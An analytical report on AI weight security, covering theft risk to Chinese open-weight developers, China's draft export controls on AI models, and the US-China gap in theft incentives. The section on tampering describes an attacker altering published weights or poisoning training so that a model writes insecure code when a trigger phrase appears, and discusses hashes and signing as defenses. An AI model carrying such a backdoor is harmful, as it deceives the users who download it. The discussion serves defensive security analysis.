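Keeping the weights secret before release can also protect people outside the company. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company wanted two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. If someone had stolen the weights on 15 August, the delay would no longer have protected anyone.

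*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) provides a model for estimating how much this risk matters. Defenders given early access benefit only if they put protections in place before the public release and before an adversary gets a comparable model, by theft or any other route. The baseline assumes that sophisticated adversaries succeed at a rate of 0.95 a year, which gives them a 3.6 per cent chance in any two-week period. If a defender needs 30 days on average to act, a two-week delay gives it about a 37 per cent chance of being ready in time, and removing the adversary would raise that by less than one percentage point. On these assumptions, a longer delay would help defenders far more than tighter security during a short one. However, Commey's rates are assumptions, and a company known to have a dangerous model might attract thieves faster.

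### What a company keeps after publishing

A downloaded model includes the weights and the information needed to run them, so it reveals the architecture. ChinaTalk concludes that much of the intellectual property in an open-weight model is effectively public. It still does not include everything the developer used to make the model, and most companies keep the following:

- **Training data.** This includes text that the company bought, wrote or had people label, and the practice tasks it designed for the model.
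- **Data pipelines.** These are the programs that collect, clean, filter and mix the data. They embody many decisions that researchers reached by expensive trial and error.
- **Training code.** It runs the training process across thousands of chips and deals with their failures. The code takes up far less space than the weights, so a thief can remove it more easily.
- **Unreleased checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. Companies also keep versions they tested and decided not to launch.
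- **The next model.** Its weights are as secret as those of any closed model until the company publishes them.

China's commerce ministry also sees value in this material. The draft export rules that ChinaTalk analysed cover key checkpoints, source code and methods for training efficiently, as well as the weights.

GLM-5.3 illustrates how much value can lie outside a published file. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai built it on the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2 and credited all of the improvement to further training. That training was more reinforcement learning in artificial practice environments, where a model attempts tasks and learns from automatic scores. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026) reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, the score on Terminal Bench 3.0, a test of computer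 work, rose from 4.6 to 28.3. The score on DeepSWE, a programming test, rose from 46.2 to 66.9.

Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June had the model this improvement started from, but not the practice environments or the programs that scored its attempts. A rival with enough chips might have gained more by stealing those than by stealing GLM-5.3, because it could also have used them to improve its own models.

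An intruder in DeepSeek's systems in early July could probably have found better models than the ones on its download page, even though the company published its weights regularly. The cheaper V4 Flash model it released that summer unexpectedly beat the April preview of V4 Pro in several independent tests, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026). Reuters took this as a sign that DeepSeek had improved its technology rapidly since the preview.

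Some Chinese developers also publish part of their methods, which leaves less for an attacker to steal. Z.ai built its training system on two open-source technologies, slime and SAO, according to SiliconANGLE. With the Kimi K3 weights, Moonshot published a technical report, code for fast computation on chips, and tools for running AI agents at large scale. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) also reports Moonshot's claim that its new architecture gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of computing. If the claim is true, Moonshot has published an insight that a closed competitor would try hard to protect.

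Unpublished material becomes harder to guard when companies train on rented computers abroad. In a 2025 case that 80,000 Hours describes, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data. They had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips and planned to train a model there and fly home with it. Sending the data over the internet could have taken months. Throughout such a project, the data and the unfinished weights sit in a building the developer does not control, and the finished model has to pass through two airports.

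Test results can also be a valuable secret. Kimi K3's launch and benchmark scores set off a fall in AI-related shares, according to *China’s Moonshot releases breakthrough AI model for free download* (2026), from the Emirati news agency WAM. Someone who had read those scores a week earlier could have profited by betting against the shares, even though Moonshot planned to publish the weights.

### Published weights still need protection against tampering

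Copying a public file is harmless, but an attacker could still alter the file, which may harm everyone who downloads it. The altered model could behave normally in most situations but write insecure code when a particular phrase appears in its instructions. Users would struggle to find such a change among trillions of numbers.

Protecting the file after publication is cheap. The developer calculates a cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if anything in the file changes, and publishes it somewhere an attacker cannot easily alter. A user who downloads the 893 gigabytes of DeepSeek's August V4-Pro can calculate the file's hash and compare it with the published one. The developer can also sign the file digitally to prove where it came from. Neither method helps users who do not check, or who use the model through a hosting company that runs an altered copy.

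Preventing sabotage before publication is much more expensive. If an intruder has poisoned the training data or changed a checkpoint, the developer will calculate a correct hash for a compromised model. Defending against this requires limits on who can change the weights, checks on the code that runs near them, and records of where the data came from. Many of these measures appear in the SL5 draft, where they also protect against theft. A company that publishes its weights could leave out the limits on outgoing data, which only prevent copying, but it would still need many of the others.

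Mistakes are also harder to correct in a published model. A company can replace a flawed closed model on its own servers, but users of a published model may keep the flawed copy for years. They can also get around its safeguards, as NIST (2026) points out in its evaluation of GLM-5.2. Security at the developer's offices does not prevent this.

### What openness costs in sales

The American cloud company DigitalOcean offers the August version of DeepSeek V4-Pro under a licence that allows unrestricted commercial use, and it owes DeepSeek nothing for the weights. DeepSeek, which paid to train the model, now has to compete for customers with companies that had no training costs to recover.

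A model's weights are worth stealing only before the developer publishes them, while it is still the model's sole seller. Moonshot had 11 days of exclusive sales for Kimi K3, and DeepSeek had none for its V4 Preview. A developer that waits longer to publish earns more from exclusive sales but also has more to lose from theft.

ChinaTalk takes the view that Chinese companies have won worldwide adoption and recognition "at the cost of revenue", and 80,000 Hours similarly says that open release makes it very hard to earn money. Its estimate of a tenfold gap in earnings between the leading Chinese and American companies seems to support this. But openness is only one of several differences that could produce such a gap:

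- ChatGPT has more than twice as many users every week as ByteDance's chatbot has in a month.
- In April 2026, DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million tokens of output for V4-Pro, while Anthropic charged $25 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Qu, in *China’s DeepSeek Launches Long-Awaited AI Model*.
- The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, by 80,000 Hours' figures, so American companies can serve many more paying customers.

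If Chinese companies sold half as much as their American rivals at one-seventh of the price, they would earn about 7 per cent as much. Lower sales and lower prices could therefore explain the whole gap. Publishing the weights may still be partly responsible, because competition from other hosts is one reason prices are low. But this effect has limits. DeepSeek raised its prices by up to fourfold in August 2026, according to Bloomberg's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model*, although anyone could already download the April version of V4-Pro. Moonshot charged $15 for the same amount of Kimi K3's output, more than four times DeepSeek's April price.

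The best test would compare ByteDance and other closed Chinese developers with open ones of similar size and quality, but no such comparison seems to have been published. The tenfold gap is therefore an upper limit on the effect of openness, and the true effect is probably much smaller.

Companies that publish their weights can still grow and attract investors. Bloomberg reported that Z.ai's annual recurring revenue reached $1 billion in July 2026 and that its market value was about $80 billion in August, ten times its value when it listed in January. Reuters reported that DeepSeek was planning to raise money at a valuation of about $74 billion, but thought the company had struggled to turn its fame into a lasting business.

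Z.ai has tried to keep some control over companies that host its models. According to IlSoftware.it, the published licence for GLM-5.3 requires some hosting businesses to pass a Z.ai security review if their revenue exceeds a set amount, although Bloomberg had expected a permissive licence. This condition may reduce misuse, but it also gives Z.ai influence over its largest potential competitors.

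Companies have given commercial reasons for publishing their weights. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has said he wants to win users by being more open and more widely available than the closed American models, according to WAM. Bloomberg describes Z.ai's permissive licence as a way to attract as many users and developers as possible. Lower security costs could also have influenced these decisions without being mentioned, since a company gains little by telling the public that it guards its files lightly.

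The saving is probably too small to have been the main reason for publishing. Suppose that Z.ai earns $1 billion a year and would earn 20 per cent more if it kept its weights closed. Publishing then costs it $200 million a year. If a theft would wipe out half a year's revenue and has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $50 million. With these invented figures, publishing only to avoid theft would cost four times as much as it saved, and would be worthwhile only if it cost less than 5 per cent of revenue. The company would also lose the saving if Beijing restricted open release, which analysts quoted by Shen (2026) considered possible.

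### American companies publish weights too

Several American developers also publish weights, so the split between open and closed developers does not follow nationality. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through Llama 4, released in April 2025, and Google has published the weights of its smaller Gemma models. In August 2025 OpenAI published two gpt-oss models, the larger with about 120 billion parameters. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, goes further than most Chinese companies by publishing the training data and code of its OLMo models, so an attacker has less left to steal from it than from DeepSeek.

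These releases did little to reduce the largest American companies' security burden. OpenAI no longer has to guard the weights of gpt-oss, but it still has to guard its more capable models, which a thief would target anyway. Alibaba was in a similar position when it published smaller Qwen models and kept Qwen3-Max closed. The security a company needs depends on the most valuable model it keeps closed, so it saves much on security only if it publishes its best model.

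Safety policy also gives the leading American developers a reason to keep their weights secret. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Registration works only while the weights stay secret, because a thief can run a copy without registering. The two companies must therefore guard the weights for as long as the models remain dangerous, whereas Z.ai needed to keep GLM-5.3's weights secret for only two weeks after its launch.

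## Would China's proposed export controls on AI models restore the need for secrecy?

China's proposed export controls will probably not end open releases soon, because the draft would grant automatic licences to developers that publish their weights. But publication would depend on the state's approval, and a company that was refused a licence would have to guard weights it had planned to publish.

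The proposal would add AI models to China's technology export catalogue, the official list of technologies that companies may not send abroad or may send only with a licence. The commerce and science ministries published the proposal on 16 October 2026 as Announcement 48. At the same time, they introduced a temporary duty, already in force, to register exports of the listed technologies.

### The talks of summer 2026

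The proposal followed meetings in June and July at which the commerce ministry discussed limits on foreign access to China's best models, including unreleased ones. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times, cites three unnamed people who said that Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part. Two of them said the talks covered both closed and more open models, and that the limits might apply only to future models. Only one person said that officials also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology a national-security offence.

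Reuters could not learn how the limits would work, but it pointed to a May roundtable of Chinese legal experts, summarized in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. The participants proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools, a security review for more advanced technology, and a ban on public release or foreign use of the most sensitive frontier models. Such a ban would turn the most capable open-weight developers into closed ones.

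President Xi Jinping nevertheless gave a speech in July in favour of open source. His position and the commerce ministry's may be compatible, since a government can want most models to be open and still want the power to hold back a few.

The October draft is milder than the ideas reported in July. It does not limit foreigners' use of Chinese models over the internet, and it contains no theft offence, which a list of technologies could not create. Companies seem to have influenced the text. etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) reports the view of two lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng that the ministries had changed several AI entries since a version from a few months earlier and had taken up companies' suggestions. The lawyers were speaking to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account that is affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV and was defending the policy.

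### Which technologies the draft covers

Announcement 48 lists 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. According to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), the draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17.

The banned group includes software that writes and disguises malicious code, and high-performance AI agents for defence or core government systems. It also includes large models that a company offers as a service after training them on China's "core data", the most sensitive class under the Data Security Law. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities among the technologies that would need a licence.

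The entry that matters most for weights covers the core technology of large models. Besides weights, it includes important checkpoints, source code, architecture designs and methods for training or running models efficiently. A licence would be necessary if the model meets any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten for performance, a specialised ability, amount of use, safety, training efficiency or a similar measure.

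Press accounts differ on how these tests combine. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg article, says the draft restricts models that were trained on "important data", a class less sensitive than core data, and also have 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten rank. On that reading, a developer could avoid the controls by training only on ordinary data. Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press article, mentions size and world-leading ability but no condition about training data. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) relays the South China Morning Post's account, which treats important data and the technical thresholds as separate grounds for restriction.

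Bloomberg's version is probably wrong. ChinaTalk, which quotes the annex, says that exceeding any of the three thresholds is enough. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal agrees, and describes important data as a separate entry with its own exceptions. One exception applies if important data make up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data and the developer meets further conditions, such as ensuring that the model does not reproduce the data. Under this limit, a training set of 20 trillion tokens could include up to 20 billion tokens of important data. The firm stresses that a model covered by the exception is still subject to the thresholds for core technology.

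### Which models meet the thresholds

No released Chinese model is thought to meet the first test. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from a 2023 American executive order. Chinese companies have much less computing power than American ones.

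Many Chinese models also use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only part of the network for each token and so reduces the computing needed for a model of a given size. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has, as its name indicates, 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. It would have to be trained on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, but it easily meets the size test.

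ChinaTalk lists Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two Alibaba models, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, as having at least 2 trillion parameters. Their exact sizes are less certain. 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* gives 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3 and 3.5 trillion for Qwen 3.8, but it also attributes Anthropic's Mythos 5 to OpenAI, so its figures may be unreliable.

The ranking test could cover several smaller models. The draft does not specify a ranking body, and existing ones often disagree. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 might qualify because it is good at finding security flaws, and a cheap DeepSeek model because it is heavily used. Outsiders usually rank a model after they can use it, but an open-weight developer that publishes its model on launch day has to know beforehand whether it needs a licence.

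| Model | 10^26 operations | 2 trillion parameters | Top-ten rank | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Below | Above | Possible | Published weights exempt; unpublished core technology needs a licence |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Below | Above | Possible | Sending the weights abroad needs a licence unless Baidu has published them |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Below | Above | Possible | As for ERNIE 5.0, with Alibaba as the developer |
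| GLM-5.3 | Below | Below | Possible | Published weights exempt; the rest needs a licence if the model ranks |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Below | Below | Possible | As for GLM-5.3 |

The models these companies train next matter more. ChinaTalk expects the next releases from DeepSeek and Z.ai to exceed 2 trillion parameters, and Bloomberg reports that Alibaba announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion. A company could keep its parameter count just below the threshold, but that would be a poor choice if a larger model would have been clearly better, and the controls could still cover the smaller model if it ranked in the top ten.

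### What companies could still do

The exemptions would leave most current business alone. In answers to reporters that the technology site IT Home reprinted, the commerce ministry set out how it would treat each way of reaching foreign users:

| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Technology already public through open source or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| Access through a programming interface, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
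| Small versions that run on a user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Publishing covered technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Installing a covered model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Installing a covered model elsewhere abroad | Ordinary licence |

The catalogue exempts online access because users never receive the model's weights. A customer in Berlin can send questions to ERNIE 5.0, for example, without the catalogue counting anything as an export from China.

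The rule on installation abroad would give companies a reason to keep weights on their own servers. A Chinese developer would presumably need an ordinary licence to put a closed, covered model on an American company's cloud, while installing it in the developer's own data centre in Singapore would qualify for an automatic licence. The ministry considers the risk on a company's own cloud "relatively controllable". This makes sense for security, because every additional operator is another organisation a thief could attack.

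Automatic licensing means, in the ministry's words, that companies can basically export as soon as they file, but publication would still count as an export. Moonshot can now decide by itself to put a file online. Under the draft, it would have to tell the government first if the file contained covered technology. Akin notes that the ministry has not released all the details of these simplified procedures. It is therefore unclear whether officials could refuse an automatic licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to treat the proposed exemptions as already in force.

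### What is already in force

The consultation closed on 15 November 2026, and no final version of the catalogue seems to have appeared by early December. The ministries proposed the previous revision on 2 January 2025 and issued the final text more than six months later, on 15 July (Geopolitechs, *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, 2025). At the same pace, the AI controls would arrive in late April 2027.

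Until then, only the registration duty applies. etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) summarises its terms. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad, or lets a foreign entity become its owner or controller. The ministry can add cases. The duty also covers exports already in progress. In ChinaTalk's view, the rule on foreign control puts deals like Meta's attempt to buy Manus under export control, even if the start-up has moved abroad.

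Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They report the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value, and, according to ChinaTalk, the technology's secrecy grade. An open release has no particular recipient and no contract, but the reporting form has a field for exports without a contract. ChinaTalk says this may refer to open-source releases and to code that a company shares with its own foreign branches.

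DeepSeek and the Hong Kong-listed AI company MiniMax were the first reported users of the system. Yuyuan Tantian wrote on 22 October that both had completed registration and the procedures for open-sourcing and licensing abroad. The Business Times quotes it as saying that AI companies could carry on "as usual". If the post is accurate, the process took at most six days.

English-language headlines said that the two companies had "won approval", but the Chinese text that etnet reproduces refers to registration. Registering means informing the government, whereas the government can refuse approval. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) points out that the post identified no model versions, destination countries or documents. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval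 for AI global use*.

### How much more a company would have to guard

If licences for open releases are truly automatic, the controls will hardly change what developers need to protect. Moonshot could have applied for a licence in the 11 days between launching Kimi K3 and publishing its weights, or while it was still testing the model.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) describes the existing procedure for getting an ordinary licence to export restricted technologies. The exporter must first obtain a letter of intent, which local officials have 30 business days to decide on, before it may negotiate seriously with a foreign party. After signing a contract, it applies for the licence, which can take another 15 business days. The two reviews can therefore take nine weeks in total, and the procedure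 is designed for exports with a buyer, which an open release doesn't have.

The invented figures used earlier to estimate losses from theft gave an expected loss of about $166,000 for a secrecy period of 11 days. If licensing stretched that period to 63 days, the expected loss would be about $5.4 million, or 33 times as much.

A refusal would be far more expensive. If the weights stayed secret for a year, the expected loss would be about $183 million on the same assumptions. Even a 10 per cent chance of refusal, with a 90 per cent chance of publishing after 11 days, would raise the expected loss to about $18 million, more than 100 times the original figure. Part of this increase reflects a benefit, because a company that remains the only seller of its model may earn more from it. But it would still have to protect those earnings, and it would lose the users it had hoped to win by publishing.

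A year would also give more capable attackers time to finish an operation. Secure buildings and chips take years to prepare, so an open-weight developer that takes the risk of a ban seriously would have to invest in them before it knew whether it needed them. If officials never refused it a licence, the money would have bought little more than some security for its unpublished work.

The draft would ban the export of models trained on core data, with no option to obtain a licence, so developers would have to keep those models secret for the long term. Most commercial developers can avoid this by leaving core data out of training. A developer that adapts a model for the armed forces or the power grid might not be able to, but it would probably have kept that version closed anyway.

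Staff could also bear some of the new burden. People who break technology-trade rules can already be banned from leaving China, and the catalogue would extend those rules to training methods and architecture designs. The ministry plans automatic licences for joint research that uses foreign resources, but engineers are unlikely to apply for one before a casual conversation with a colleague abroad.

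In its explanation, the ministry neither requires developers to reach a particular level of security nor offers to pay for it. Export controls restrict what owners may do with their technology but do not stop theft. If the state forbade publication, the company would bear the cost of keeping the weights secret, apart from any help from the counter-intelligence services.

### Whether Beijing will end open releases

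The government has given several signs that it wants open releases to continue. The ministry listed support for open source as one of its two aims for the AI entries and said companies could still freely export the great majority of AI technology. On 21 November the Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, celebrated the success of Chinese open-source models, according to *国产大模型引领全球开源生态！累计下载量突破100亿次* (谢, 2026). That article's headline gives their total downloads as more than 10 billion. The government would have little reason to advertise these releases if it planned to end them within months.

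State media present the new entries as routine. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* quotes analysts who say that a country that now exports technology as well as importing it has to update its export control catalogue, and that companies can still export restricted technologies legally. A commentary in HK01 describes a larger change, arguing that China used to worry about foreigners cutting off its supplies and now has advantages of its own to guard. It also says that ordinary exchange will probably continue.

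Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that the draft was "more than routine maintenance". The catalogue's history supports him. In 2020 Beijing added algorithms to it after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless an American company bought its US business. ChinaTalk describes the recent additions, mostly in rare earths, magnets and batteries, as a way to collect technologies that other countries depend on.

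Open weights are less useful than rare earths for applying trade pressure. Officials can block exports of magnet technology to one country and allow them to another, but anyone who downloads a published model can pass it on. To keep a new model from American companies, Beijing would have to stop its developer from publishing it anywhere. Chinese developers would then lose their users in Asia, Africa and Europe, so a general ban is unattractive even in a serious trade dispute.

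A ban on a single model seems more plausible. The ministry says it fears that criminals or hostile groups could use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and Z.ai has already delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking skills. A much stronger successor might fall under the entries on both vulnerability discovery and large models. Officials might then prefer to keep it in China, as the legal experts proposed in May for the most sensitive models. Its developer would have to guard it for as long as it remained dangerous, much as Anthropic has to guard Mythos.

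The draft may shorten some secrecy periods before the final version takes effect. ChinaTalk points out that companies have an incentive to publish large models before then, because technology that is already public stays outside the controls. A developer with a finished 3-trillion-parameter model can publish it now after registering, or wait and need a licence that may not be granted automatically.

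## Which side does the threat of theft fall on more heavily?

The threat of weight theft falls more heavily on American developers, mainly because they have better models and their Chinese rivals would gain more from a copy. Chinese developers probably face equally capable attackers, but American agencies have more reason to find out what a Chinese laboratory is doing, or to disrupt its work, than to steal its weights.

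The threat of theft depends on what a thief would gain from a developer's weights, whether the thief could use them, how capable the thief is and how exposed the developer is. American and Chinese developers differ most clearly in what a thief would gain. On the other factors, they are closer or there is too little evidence to rank them.

### Why a follower gains more than a leader

Stolen weights are useful to a thief only if they are better than the models it already has. A Chinese developer that is six months behind could gain about six months by copying the best American model. A leading American developer that copied the best Chinese model would get a model worse than its own, and often one it could download for free a few weeks later.

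A stolen model's advantage shrinks as the thief's own research catches up. If the thief starts six months behind and keeps its usual pace, the copy is six months better than the thief's own model on the first day, three months better after three months, and no better after six. If using a model that is one month better for one month counts as one unit, the total gain is 6²/2, or 18 units. With a four-month gap, it is 8 units. The gain grows with the square of the gap, so a leader that doubles its lead makes its weights four times as attractive to steal. The gain would be larger if the copy also sped up the thief's research.

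Advocates of stronger security often say a thief would gain much more. *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, says an adversary could match a developer's trillions of dollars and decades of work by stealing one file. Gekker and colleagues write that a theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". If Chinese models are about six months behind, a copy of a released American model cannot move them forward by years. A thief might gain more from a model that a company still uses only internally, or from the company's methods. RAND's 2026 study warns that the theft of algorithmic insights could compress years of progress.

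Theft also saves the thief money. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, estimated in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* that the savings are at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably much more once staff and infrastructure are included. Models have since become more expensive. CSIS's *Protecting Our Edge* cites reports that GPT-5 cost more than $2 billion to develop.

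On RAND's scale, a standard operation by a leading intelligence agency costs up to $10 million. If only one in ten succeeded, each successful theft would cost about $100 million, a twentieth of the reported cost of GPT-5. Spending that much to copy the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025 would have made no sense, since the company claimed to have trained it for $6 million and released the weights for free.

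A government may want model weights for purposes that have little to do with commerce. In *Artificial Intelligence*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, RAND president Matheny (2023) said he lay awake worrying about AI-designed cyber and biological weapons. He thought the models used to design them would most likely be stolen from the United States or built with American technology.

A stolen copy is safer for this kind of work than a paid account because the developer cannot monitor how it is used. In September 2026 Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to search for unknown software flaws and found several in a major security product. Martin reports that Anthropic identified two of the group's members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Anthropic could not have traced them if they had been running a stolen copy on their own machines.

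### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates from 2026 put the gap at four to seven months, but they measure different things. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability and also has an index of cyber skills, whose latest result appears in *Open-weight models*. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) described its own cyber tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and its American counterpart, CAISI, assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July.

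| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best open-weight and closed models on the general index | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models on 70 short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models in simulated attacks on whole networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 on overall ability | About 6 months |
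| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models on the cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours, late 2026 | The best Chinese and American models across dozens of tests | 6.5 months |

Most of these estimates compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The leading open models are Chinese, so this matters little unless a Chinese company such as ByteDance has a closed model that is better than any of them.

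Epoch's four-month estimate may understate how far Chinese models lag. It measures the time since a closed model first reached the same score, so it depends on when American companies happened to make large jumps. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6 in April 2026, with a range of 148 to 159 that overlaps GPT-5.5's.

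AISI's two results differ because long attacks require more than isolated skills. Its main simulation is of a company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer simulations and the simulated networks have no active defenders.

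The average gap may understate what a thief would gain from the best models. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber skill it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. AISI and CAISI later jointly tested Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks. One test measured how far each model got toward exploiting 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome.

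Some critics think the usual tests are misleading. A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, argues that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot train on, as on public ones. By that estimate, Epoch's four-month gap would be nearly eight months. The post also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often keep their questions secret by running Chinese models on other companies' servers, which may run the models badly. The newsletter Interconnects objects that both CAISI and Epoch test coding with very simple software rather than the tools that developers train their models to use.

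Estimates of the gap differ by only a few months, but the difference matters for theft because the thief's gain grows with the square of the gap. A thief gains about three times as much from a seven-month gap as from a four-month gap, and four times as much from an eight-month gap.

### Whether a thief could use the copy

A shortage of chips limits what China could do with a stolen model. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power and manufactures about 50 times as much. The gap in computing power is smaller because Chinese companies also buy, smuggle and rent American chips, which will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese factories also lack the fast memory that AI chips need, and Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 per cent of its AI chips in 2026.

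If both countries devoted the same share of their chips to running the same model, China could run about a sixteenth as many copies as the United States, whether to serve users or to work as automated research assistants. A theft would then end the American developer's exclusive use of the model but leave the developer with most of its advantage in scale.

The need for secrecy would further limit a commercial thief. Many Chinese companies rent computers abroad, and Tencent has a deal to rent top chips from the American company Oracle. Putting stolen American weights on those machines would risk discovery. If a company sold access to the stolen model under its own name, the owner could compare its answers with the original's. The thief would also have to rewrite the software that runs the model if the owner had built it for Google's or Amazon's own chips.

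The chip shortage doesn't protect much against a thief with modest computing needs. An intelligence agency could run a stolen copy on a few servers to search for software flaws or plan a weapon. The shortage therefore protects an American developer's sales much better than it protects national security.

Scarce computing power can also increase the motive to steal. A developer with few chips may be unable to repeat a rival's training run, but it can copy the resulting model. Epoch speculatively estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, about 33 times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. Theft also frees the chips that training would have required for other work, such as running the stolen model. Generating text takes about a third as many operations per token as training does, so the computing power needed to train a model on 20 trillion tokens could generate up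 to 60 trillion tokens with a stolen model of the same size. The actual total would usually be lower because chips tend to work less efficiently when they generate text.

This motive applies mainly to the newest models, because followers learn to match older ones with much less computing power. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, about the same as xAI's Grok 4, which was released in July 2025 and scored 147.4. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about one eighty-sixth as much computing power as xAI did. A thief who took six months to steal and adapt Grok 4 would have gained almost nothing.

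American chip controls limit what a Chinese company could do with stolen weights, but they also make theft a more attractive substitute for training. The limit probably matters more to a company that wants millions of customers, and the added incentive to a state that wants a few copies of the best model. An American thief would have plenty of chips to run stolen Chinese weights, but would already have better models for general use.

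### How capable the attackers are

Intelligence services in both countries could mount the strongest kinds of attack in RAND's scale. IAPS lists recent Chinese operations that breached Microsoft, the US State Department and American telephone companies. After the telephone breach, US officials recommended that Americans use encrypted messaging. In testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, Lohn (2026) described hacking as one of many tools the Chinese Communist Party uses to acquire American technology. The party also buys data from vendors, collects it through cars and drones, and intercepts it in transit.

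Arnold cites a former FBI director who said the bureau opened a new China-related counter-intelligence investigation every 12 hours, or about 730 a year. These investigations cover every industry, and an investigation does not prove theft.

Evidence of American hacking capability comes mostly from leaks. In March 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. The documents indicated that the NSA had broken into the servers of Huawei, already one of China's largest technology companies, and obtained source code for some of its products. An agency capable of this could plausibly break into an AI start-up with a few hundred staff. No public evidence establishes which country's hackers are better today.

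China probably has the advantage in recruiting insiders. Its intelligence services can look for recruits among the many Chinese nationals at American laboratories and pressure their relatives in China, although presumably almost none of these employees are involved in espionage. The CIA would have to find recruits at companies that employ few foreigners, in a country with extensive surveillance and growing travel restrictions.

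AI is also making some attacks cheaper. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers in either country can download the model. Most laboratories do not keep their weights on an isolated network, which would withstand cheap attacks on ordinary software.

### What thieves are known to have taken

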